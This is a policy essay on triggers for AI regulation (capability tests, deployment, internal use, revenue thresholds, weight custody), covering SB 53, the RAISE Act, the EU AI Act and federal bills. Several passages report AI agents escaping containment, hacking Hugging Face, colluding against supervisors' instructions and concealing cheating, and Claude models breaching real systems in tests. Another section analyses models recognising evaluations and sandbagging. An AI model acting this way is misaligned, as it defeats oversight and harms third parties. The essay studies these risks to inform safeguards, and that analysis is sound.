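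The trait of deceiving humans may be even broader. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination. If that counts as a capacity to deceive, at least one existing system had it. Much weaker models can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one, so a court would need a way to tell a dangerous capacity for deception from a routine one.

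According to Roll Call, Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI and that he expects medical breakthroughs from the technology. He may be right about small or specialised systems, but his answer does little to address the objection for a general-purpose frontier model with one of the traits. The sponsors could defend the bill more boldly by saying that they mean to cover current models. A ban on precursors has to apply before superintelligence exists, and if one company's models already speed up its research, waiting may be the greater risk. The dispute would then be about whether to stop frontier development, which careful drafting could not resolve.

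Some critics accept part of that case. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban that applies only in the United States. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill. But Reason found that the existing bill uses the term only once, without defining it, so a narrower law would first need a definition.

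### Testing before the duty to test

Capability triggers are circular. Suppose a law requires extensive safety testing of any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. A developer that has just finished a model doesn't know whether the model can do this, so it has to test the model to learn whether the law requires testing. A careful developer will do so anyway, but a careless one can skip the tests and say, perhaps truthfully, that it had no reason to think the law applied.

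Caputo raises a version of this problem about the AI Act, asking whether every general-purpose model must be evaluated to see whether it presents a systemic risk. The compute threshold avoids this problem because the developer can calculate training compute without knowing anything about the model's abilities. This is probably the best argument for keeping compute as a trigger, even in a law meant to target only capability. A legislature could instead require a short, cheap test of every model above some small size, and a full evaluation only of those that did well.

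The circularity is worse when the law bans the model outright. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a developer could test a system for precursor traits only after building it, so a developer that found one would already have developed and possessed a banned system. A workable ban would need to let developers test a new model, report a bad result and delete the weights without going to prison. Scaling laws are not much help in foreseeing these traits, since they predict a model's overall error better than any particular ability, and Caputo notes that some abilities have appeared without warning.

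A test result also depends on how the test is set up. A model that fails a hacking test with one attempt and no tools might pass with a thousand attempts and good supporting software. The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" in the bill's first outline was a way of dealing with this, but somebody would still have to define "easily". Otherwise a company could download a harmless model in January and possess a banned one in June because someone else had published better software for running it.

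### Models that recognise tests

Tests can also give wrong results because a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. In the July 2026 Hugging Face attack, for example, AI agents understood they were being tested and acted on it. METR investigated and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Axios reported that the agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

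Those agents were trying to score well, but the greater worry for a legal trigger is a model that deliberately scores badly, because a low score on a test for dangerous abilities leads to fewer restrictions. The attack shows that agents can work out that a score matters, coordinate to influence it and conceal what they are doing. Those are most of the skills a model would need to fail deliberately, although the attack is not evidence that models do so. The developer would also benefit from a low score, so it would have little reason to look hard for deliberate failure.

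Testers can make it harder for a model to fail a test deliberately. They can train a copy of the model on similar tasks to bring out any hidden abilities, or disguise the test as ordinary work. Neither method can prove that an ability is absent, and disguising a test gets harder as models get better at detecting small signs of one.

The safest approach is therefore for the law to treat high and low scores on capability tests differently. A high score would bring a model under the law whatever its training compute, once testers had ruled out cheating. A low score alone would not release a model that had crossed the compute threshold, because a model could hide its abilities during a test but could not change the amount of compute used to train it. The developer could still earn an exemption with evidence beyond the model's own performance, such as records of what the training data contained.

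## The case for deployment as the trigger

Even the most capable model harms nobody while its weights sit unused on a disk. Supporters of a deployment trigger conclude that the danger comes from use, so a developer's duties should begin when it makes the model available outside the company. Product law has long worked this way. A carmaker can crash a prototype with bad brakes on its own test track, and its duties to buyers begin only when it sells the car.

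Using deployment as the trigger has practical advantages. A sale has a date and an identifiable seller. Inspectors can buy the product and test it without asking the company for access. A release is also much easier to notice than a training run or a file on a private disk. A law based on release can still require earlier work by making safety tests a condition of release.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng opposed SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, because he thought legislators should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so nobody can establish that it is safe by testing the model alone. Taken strictly, this argument supports duties on users more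 strongly than duties on developers at release. Some developers have also supported duties tied to release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has "long advocated for risk assessment requirements on commercially released models".

### Events and roles in the EU AI Act

Placing a model on the market is one of the two main events that trigger duties under the EU AI Act. A company does this when it first supplies the model in the EU as part of its business, whether or not it charges. Downloads and network access both count. A developer in California that sells its model's answers to a hospital in Madrid has therefore placed the model on the EU market, even if American lawyers disagree about whether this is an export.

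A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system to an organisation for first use, or first uses the system itself in the EU. A hospital that built its own emergency triage tool and never sold it would put the tool into service on the day its nurses started using it. The term applies to complete systems, meaning a model and the software around it.

The company that supplies a model or system is its "provider", and an organisation that uses an AI system in its professional work is a "deployer". The term "deployer" is confusing because in American bills the company that deploys a model is usually the one that releases it. Suppose a software firm uses a developer's model to build a product that summarises patient records, and a hospital buys it. The developer is the model's provider, the software firm is the system's provider, and the hospital is the deployer.

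The developer must document how it trained and tested the model and give the software firm the information needed to build on it. If the model is above the Act's compute threshold, the developer normally has the systemic-risk duties as well. Deployers have duties mainly when a system is "high-risk", as many medical and hiring tools are. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, have people oversee it and stop using it if it proves dangerous. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

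Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, justifies this division mainly by control, with each party having duties over the part it can change. The developer decides how to train the model and which safeguards to build in, while the hospital decides who uses it and whether anyone checks its answers.

A developer that publishes its weights as part of its business also places the model on the market. This happens once, on the day of publication, no matter how many people download the file later. A company that builds a product from the download becomes the provider of that product, and a hospital that uses the product becomes a deployer. A student who runs the model for private purposes is neither a provider nor a deployer, and the same is true of a bank that only stores a copy.

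The Act excuses developers from some documentation duties if they publish a model under a free and open-source licence. Teichmann explains that the developer has given up control over how people use the model, so the burden moves to whoever deploys it. This is a weak reason for leniency towards a dangerous model, because the developer chose to give up control and knew the choice could not be reversed. The Act avoids most of the problem by denying the exemption to models with systemic risk.

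### A US bill with daily fines

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the testing bill mentioned earlier, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would forbid anyone to deploy a model above its compute threshold unless they take part in the Energy Department's tests and hand over whatever officials request, including code, training data and weights. Each day of violation would carry a fine of at least $1 million.

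The bill would require a developer to take part in the tests, but the model would not have to pass them. If officials found that a model could help terrorists build a weapon, they would write a report to inform Congress and recommend precautions, but the department would have no power to stop the developer from releasing the model.

The bill defines deployment as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", and it expressly includes open-source releases. It does not define custody. If a developer put a copy of a model on a cloud host's machines for only its own researchers to use, a court would have to decide whether the developer had deployed the model.

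The bill's duty to take part in testing begins before deployment. It applies to anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered model for use in commerce, including by taking steps to start a training run. The bill therefore combines making, owning and deploying as triggers. A bank that acquired a model from a bankrupt developer might be covered as its owner if it planned to use the model commercially, but a host with a copy of someone else's model probably would not be.

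According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, has two cosponsors and has had no floor debate. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### When the danger begins

A stored model stops being harmless if someone steals it, which can happen before release. A duty to guard weights therefore has to apply before deployment, as it does under the EU code of practice.

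Several incidents in 2026 showed that a model can also harm outsiders while its developer is testing it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Anthropic disclosed four more incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the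 models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Some of the models in these tests may already have had outside users, as Mythos 5 did by the end of June. If so, their developers might already have had duties under a deployment trigger. But duties written for a product that customers use might not cover how a company sets up its test machines.

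Supporters of a deployment trigger can correctly reply that all this harm came from use, not storage, which is a good reason to treat an idle file differently from a running agent. But they also assume that use begins at release, and these incidents show that it can begin much earlier. Developers run models even during training, when they have them practise tasks and reward good results.

Existing law provides some remedy for harm that occurs before a model is released. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state could sue without a deployment, but only after the attack had happened.

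### Models that stay inside the company

A company may never release its strongest model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how EU and US rules handle models that a developer uses only internally. Such models often have fewer safeguards than the public versions. For example, companies use "helpful-only" models trained to comply with any request. Internal models may also have permissions that no customer gets, such as changing the company's code or launching training runs. Kwon and Casper quote Amodei saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

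The EU AI Act does not make clear when a company's own use of a model becomes more than research. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but internal use can count as putting a system into service. If a model writes the code for training its successor, the company could describe the work as research or as ordinary operations. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and Anthropic's testers thought they had set up a simulation.

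The Act's preamble exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always meet their obligations. The strongest models therefore seem to be covered. But a preamble is not binding in the way the articles are, and a company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if that use happens in the EU. So a model used only by engineers in California may stay outside the Act until the company offers it in Europe.

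California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, address internal use more directly. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, but they also require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers must review those assessments before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a company may not know whether 20 engineers using a model for a month would count.

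| Rules | What they require for internal use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Risk work throughout the model's life, and reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports on a model are due only when it goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, and incident reports within 15 days | Developers do not have to register |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and registration | The register names developers but not their internal models |
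| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Taking part in testing, and handing over materials on request | Officials must already know whom to ask |

Companies can also change internal models faster than they report on them. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then trains a little further every day and connects to new tools during February. By March its abilities may be very different, although no single change looked important. Under the EU code and both state laws, the company itself largely decides which changes are big enough to report. The quarterly summaries would eventually mention the model, but they do not include the test data officials would need to check the company's account.

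Officials also have few ways to learn that an internal model exists. Customers and outside researchers can notice problems in a public model, but only employees can see an internal one. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Senate's testing bill would have no enforcement mechanism for purely internal systems. The bill's penalty clause is stricter than they suggest, because it also fines developers that fail to take part in testing, whether or not they deploy anything. But officials could not fine a company they did not know about.

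A deployment trigger may even encourage companies to delay release and keep models internal if it attaches expensive duties to release but none to internal use. Delay would normally lose a company sales, but a model that speeds up the company's own research can be very valuable without any customers.

### Moving the trigger to internal use

Legislators could address these problems by keeping a trigger based on use but choosing an earlier use. Amodei's November 2026 essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, limits on the speed of AI self-improvement, and measures to pace progress at the frontier. Under the limit on self-improvement, a developer that had trained a much stronger model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

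Amodei opposes a general pause but thinks companies need time to reduce the risks. Brittney Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that he explained in September why he had changed his mind about speed. He said that AI had started to help build its successors across the industry, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and is delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

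The proposed wait starts at a clear point, the end of training, and applies whether or not the company ever sells the model. A legislature would still have to define "much stronger". The law would need to compare each version with the last one that had gone through the process, or a developer could improve its model in ten small steps, none large enough to require a wait. The legislature would also have to define what counts as helping to build the next model. Designing a new training method obviously should count, but correcting a spelling mistake in the training code probably should not.

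Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a computer model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two. The exact figures depend on uncertain assumptions, but the reason for the short delay is convincing. While researchers wait for the new model, they keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

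The wait may be more useful as time for testing. A 60-day wait would give outside evaluators far more time than a 14-day one to examine a new model before it gained access to the company's training code. But the wait would probably not have prevented the 2026 incidents, because they happened during tests, which a company would also be running while it waited. Preventing them would take containment rules, such as a requirement to check that a test machine has no route to the internet.

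Reporting duties can also start before release. The U.S. House's *The Frontier Act*, another federal proposal, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. But its list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, and both can happen before any third party has access. A legislature can therefore keep deployment as the trigger for duties to customers and use other events to trigger security and research duties.

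### When the maker can still change the product

An AI developer can keep changing a model for years after the first sale, whereas a carmaker's influence over a car mostly ends when it leaves the factory. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes account of developers' ability to make these later changes. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product even if customers use it over a network. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless.

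The 1985 directive let a maker escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product first went on the market. Under the new directive, which replaces it, that defence fails if the defect came from software, a software update or a connected service within the maker's control, or if the maker did not supply an update that the product needed to stay safe. A maker has control if it changes the product, authorises someone else to change it or can supply updates.

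Suppose a developer launches a medical assistant in January 2027, and an update in June makes it misread some drug doses. If a patient takes too much of a medicine as a result, the developer can be liable even though the January version worked correctly. The developer can also be liable if it learns in June of a dangerous flaw in the original version and never fixes it.

The maker's control extends its liability, but that liability still starts when the maker puts the product on the market or into service. A maker that has done neither has a defence, so if someone stole an unreleased model and used it to injure people, the victims could not claim from the developer under the directive. The directive also compensates only individuals, mainly for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, which means a hospital could not use it to recover the cost of rebuilding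 its computer systems.

Published weights fit the idea of continuing control less well, because the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. According to the directive's preamble, a maker is not liable when an owner fails to install a safety update the maker supplied. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts will have to decide whether that exemption covers a company that gives its weights away and makes money from related services.

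### Anthropic's influence as a security risk

In the United States, a developer's continuing influence over its model has counted against the developer. Anthropic's contracts with the Defense Department prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses. When the company refused, he excluded Claude from the department's supply chain. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

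Hegseth relied on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude technology posing a "supply chain risk". The definition includes the risk that any person may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its function. Anthropic challenged the decision, but the D.C. Circuit ruled against it two to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

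The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. The department's internal memo also cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

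Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority considered this irrelevant, because Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority accepted that the company had acted with "noble intentions", but held that motives did not matter because it read the definition as covering any manipulation that could stop the product from working.

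Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and thought it meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whichever company replaced it would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind.

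The dispute continues in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California found that a parallel designation under another law was illegal. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the judge thought the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

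Henderson's reading seems to fit the statute better. Any AI developer that supplies new versions can change how its model behaves, as can almost any software company, so this ability alone does not explain why Claude was riskier than its rivals. Anthropic differed mainly in refusing a contract term. The department could reasonably prefer a supplier that accepted its terms, but it could do so without calling Anthropic a security risk.

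The European directive compensates injured people and the American ruling protects a military buyer, so they do not conflict legally, but they give developers opposite incentives. Under the directive, a developer that can still update its product may have to pay if it fails to fix a dangerous flaw, while under the ruling, the power to make that fix can become a reason to exclude the product. A developer could reassure the military by delivering a fixed copy and giving up control over it, but then nobody at the company could repair the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

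## The case for revenue and company size as the trigger

A developer that can change its model every week is in some ways more like a bank than a carmaker. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that US law regulates many banks and insurers as companies, with rules based partly on size, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Medicines are regulated product by product, because a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous when its manufacturer changes procedures. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to treat AI developers like banks, selecting companies by a characteristic such as research spending and then regulating all their risky conduct.

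Some risks come from how a developer's models work together, or from how the developer is run, rather than from any single model. Suppose a developer has a very capable agent with no knowledge of pathogens and an older, weaker model with extensive knowledge of them. Each might pass its own safety test, but the agent could query the older model for the information it lacks. A law that applied only to the stronger model could miss this danger. A developer could also become less safe without changing any model, for example by quietly abolishing an internal review committee.

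Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that tests based on a model's traits go out of date quickly. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which did much better than earlier models by reasoning at length before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly took fewer operations to train than the bill's threshold of 10^26, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

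A law that applies to companies also avoids some disputes over definitions. If a developer adjusts its model every day, a law that applies to models must define when the adjusted model counts as new. A law that applies to companies could instead require the developer to report every few months on any dangerous abilities it had found in the models it was training, storing or running.

Finally, a high spending threshold would leave start-ups alone. Officials with few technical experts could concentrate on the frontier companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that the United States had five to ten of these in 2025. They contrast this with rules on uses of AI, such as Texas's HB 1709, a bill that would have required risk plans from companies using AI in decisions about jobs, loans and insurance. They feared that a business might need a risk plan just to advertise a job on social media,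 because an algorithm would decide who saw the advert.

The comparison with banks works well for a developer that runs its model on its own machines, but less well for one that publishes its weights. Published copies are more like pills, because the company can't change them by improving its procedures afterwards.

### Revenue and research spending

A company's revenue can differ greatly from its spending on AI research. A supermarket chain can have $50 billion in revenue and do no AI research, while a laboratory funded by investors can spend $2 billion before its first sale. California and New York use revenue as a trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead use research spending, with $1 billion a year as their example, or spending on computing power.

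Research spending is a better guide to which companies will have powerful models, but revenue is easier to check. Revenue appears in a company's accounts and changes little once the year is over. Research spending is easier to dispute. If a company uses the same chips to serve customers by day and train models at night, someone has to decide how much of the cost is research. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test also counts planned spending, which outsiders may not know about.

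### California's two tiers

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, combines a test of the model with a test of the company. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning and other major changes. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. All their revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI.

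| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model on release | Yes | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
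| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty for breaking the reporting and framework rules | None | $1 million per violation |

The basic facts include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, which any company would probably publish anyway. The framework is much more demanding, because it must explain how the developer tests for catastrophic risks and protects unreleased weights from theft. Catastrophic risks are those that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

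SB 53 includes a custody duty, but only for large developers, and it sets no standard of protection. A company that promised weak security and kept its promise would comply. A theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the act would not require a developer to tell the state that criminals had copied its best model if they had not yet hurt anyone. By contrast, a nuclear plant must report a theft within an hour of discovering it.

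The revenue threshold was partly a political compromise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million to meet objections to the bill. They also removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The committee justified the two tiers on the grounds that companies with more resources should have stricter duties. On this view, revenue measures how much regulation a company can afford, while training compute is a proxy for danger.

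### New York's switch from spending to revenue

According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the RAISE Act as legislators originally passed it in 2025 applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. It also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing power. This rule would have covered many of the small, capable versions made by large developers.

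Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also removed the clause on distilled models and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two states' laws as identical in scope, apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's.

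The duties are also mostly the same. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about new models and report incidents, but only large ones need a framework. New York's deadline for incident reports is shorter. The amending bill, printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026), exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Large developers must also tell the state who owns them and pay a share of the cost of regulating them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can add reporting requirements, so it could require developers to report thefts that have not yet hurt anyone.

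As in California, the penalties apply only to large developers. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the act bans smaller frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk but provides no way to enforce the ban against them.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

No federal measure appears to have displaced either law by early December 2026. In December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which aimed to check state AI laws he considered excessive, including through possible lawsuits. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite his warning.

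Congress can override state law, and several members have tried to. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft has become law.

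The privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal attempt to erase state AI laws since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differences between states to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

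### A start-up with no revenue

Suppose investors give a start-up $3 billion. In 2027 it spends $1.5 billion on research and trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, but sells nothing. The final training run would take about 70 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $140 million, less than a tenth of the research spending.

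Under SB 53, the start-up becomes a frontier developer when it begins the training run. It must report incidents and must not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. But it doesn't need a safety framework, so the act does not require it to explain how it protects its weights. If it ignores its reporting duties, California cannot fine it under the act.

If the start-up launches a product in January 2028 and earns $600 million that year, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029. Until then, it could serve millions of customers with only the lighter duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it from 2027. New York's original test would also have covered it once its training costs passed $100 million, so the amendments released this kind of company from the heavier duties.

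If a supermarket chain bought a controlling share of the start-up, the chain's revenue would count and the start-up would become a large developer, even though the model would be no more dangerous than before.

### A large retailer with a downloaded model

Suppose a retailer with $50 billion in revenue downloads an open-weight frontier model and runs it on its own servers to answer customers' questions. The retailer has no duties under SB 53 because it has not trained a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would also exempt it unless it spent $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research.

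Fine-tuning the model on a few million customer conversations would probably not change this. Under SB 53, the computing power used for the original training and any later changes is added together to determine whether the model is a frontier model. But the law's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the retailer has used very little.

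A test based on revenue alone would cover the retailer, along with oil companies and airlines that do no AI research, so both states' tests also require a frontier model. New York's bill penalizes any person who "develops, deploys, or operates" a large frontier model without filing the required disclosure, but only large frontier developers have to file one.

### A company that splits

Suppose a developer with $900 million in revenue splits into a research company that trains the models and a sales company that receives all the revenue. If one holding company owns both, they are affiliates, so the research company is still a large developer.

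Splitting the training between affiliates might work better. Suppose one affiliate trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and another continues with 6 × 10^25 more. The finished model is a frontier model because its training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total. But neither affiliate used more than 10^26 itself, and SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue without expressly combining their computing power. The reading that protects the retailer could therefore also protect these companies. New York's bill is clearer on this, because its definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert.

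The owners could also separate the companies completely. If the sales company had different owners and paid the research company $400 million a year for its models, the research company would fall below the revenue threshold. Officials would then have to show that someone still controlled both, and SB 53 does not say how large an ownership share amounts to control. New York's ownership disclosures would not help much, because only companies that already count as large have to file them.

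Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about such schemes, because banking, labour and bankruptcy law all have ways to treat related companies as one, and because so few companies are at the frontier that a sham division would be obvious. Their argument is convincing for a famous developer that suddenly splits in two, but less so for a new group that investors set up as separate companies from the beginning.

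### Small developers, foreign developers and people with copies

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute figure and adds a revenue test for its main duties. The new law's narrow scope and much lighter duties burden innovation less, but the law does not address his concern about smaller models. The legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

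The laws are also hard to apply to foreign developers. New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so a Chinese company could come under it because someone runs its published model in Manhattan, but it would be difficult to collect a fine from a company with no American office. The compute test may also exclude such companies. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model described earlier, would have needed training on about 160 trillion tokens to pass 10^26 operations, so it is probably outside both laws, however much its developer earns.

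People who steal or download a model have no duties under either law, because they did not train it. Both laws define catastrophic risk to include risks from storing a model, but only when its developer stores it. A cloud host with a full copy of someone else's model would have no duties either.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which few companies can afford. They accept that regulating large companies may stop being enough if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models. In that case, they write, strict rules on the use and possession of powerful models might be needed, although these would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between countries. They would still want rules for the largest developers, whose newest models would pose their own risks.

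This is a significant concession to supporters of a possession trigger, but it applies to a later stage, when many people can make or obtain dangerous models. A single theft could bring that stage forward for the stolen model. The strongest part of the company-based approach is therefore regulating the developer's security before a theft, and the approach offers much less after a copy is stolen.

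Revenue is a poor basis for deciding who should guard model weights, because a thief wants the model whatever its developer earns. It also doesn't reliably show what a company can afford. A start-up with little revenue but $3 billion from investors could pay for excellent security. Revenue makes more sense for deciding who must write long reports, because the main concern there is the burden on small companies.

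### Combining and revising thresholds

Legislators can combine thresholds by requiring a company to meet all of them or any one of them. California and New York reserve the heavier duties of their upper tier for companies that exceed both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, so a company can avoid those duties by falling below either figure. A rich developer that trains an excellent model with 5 × 10^25 operations is outside both tiers. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could instead accept either of two tests. If the upper tier covered frontier developers with $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending, it would include a frontier start-up that has less revenue but spends that much on research.

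*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned from experts after his veto, advises against relying on a single measure for every purpose. It compares possible thresholds by how early a developer can know the figure, how easily anyone can measure it and whether outsiders can verify it. Revenue does well by those standards. The report cites the EU's AI Act, which lets officials consider evidence other than training compute, such as whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

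The report also recommends having a way to replace the measures as well as update the numbers. California followed this advice only in part. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the final version, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and can recommend new ones, including ones based on a model's abilities. Only the legislature can adopt these recommendations, the first of which are due by 1 January 2027.

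## Whether custody duties survive free copying

Laws triggered by revenue, training compute or deployment mostly cover developers and leave out a person who has stolen a model. A duty on anyone who holds a model would cover the thief, at least formally. The main objection is that custody law developed around things that can be in only one place at a time, so the methods that work for uranium and controlled drugs may fail for a file that anyone can copy.

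### Counting copies

Nuclear plants look for losses by calculating the inventory difference, which is the stock they should have minus the stock they find. Suppose a developer begins the month with 40 copies of a model on its servers, makes 10 more and deletes 5. It should have 45. If an intruder copies the model to a machine outside the company, staff will still find 45 copies on the servers, so the inventory difference will be zero despite the theft.

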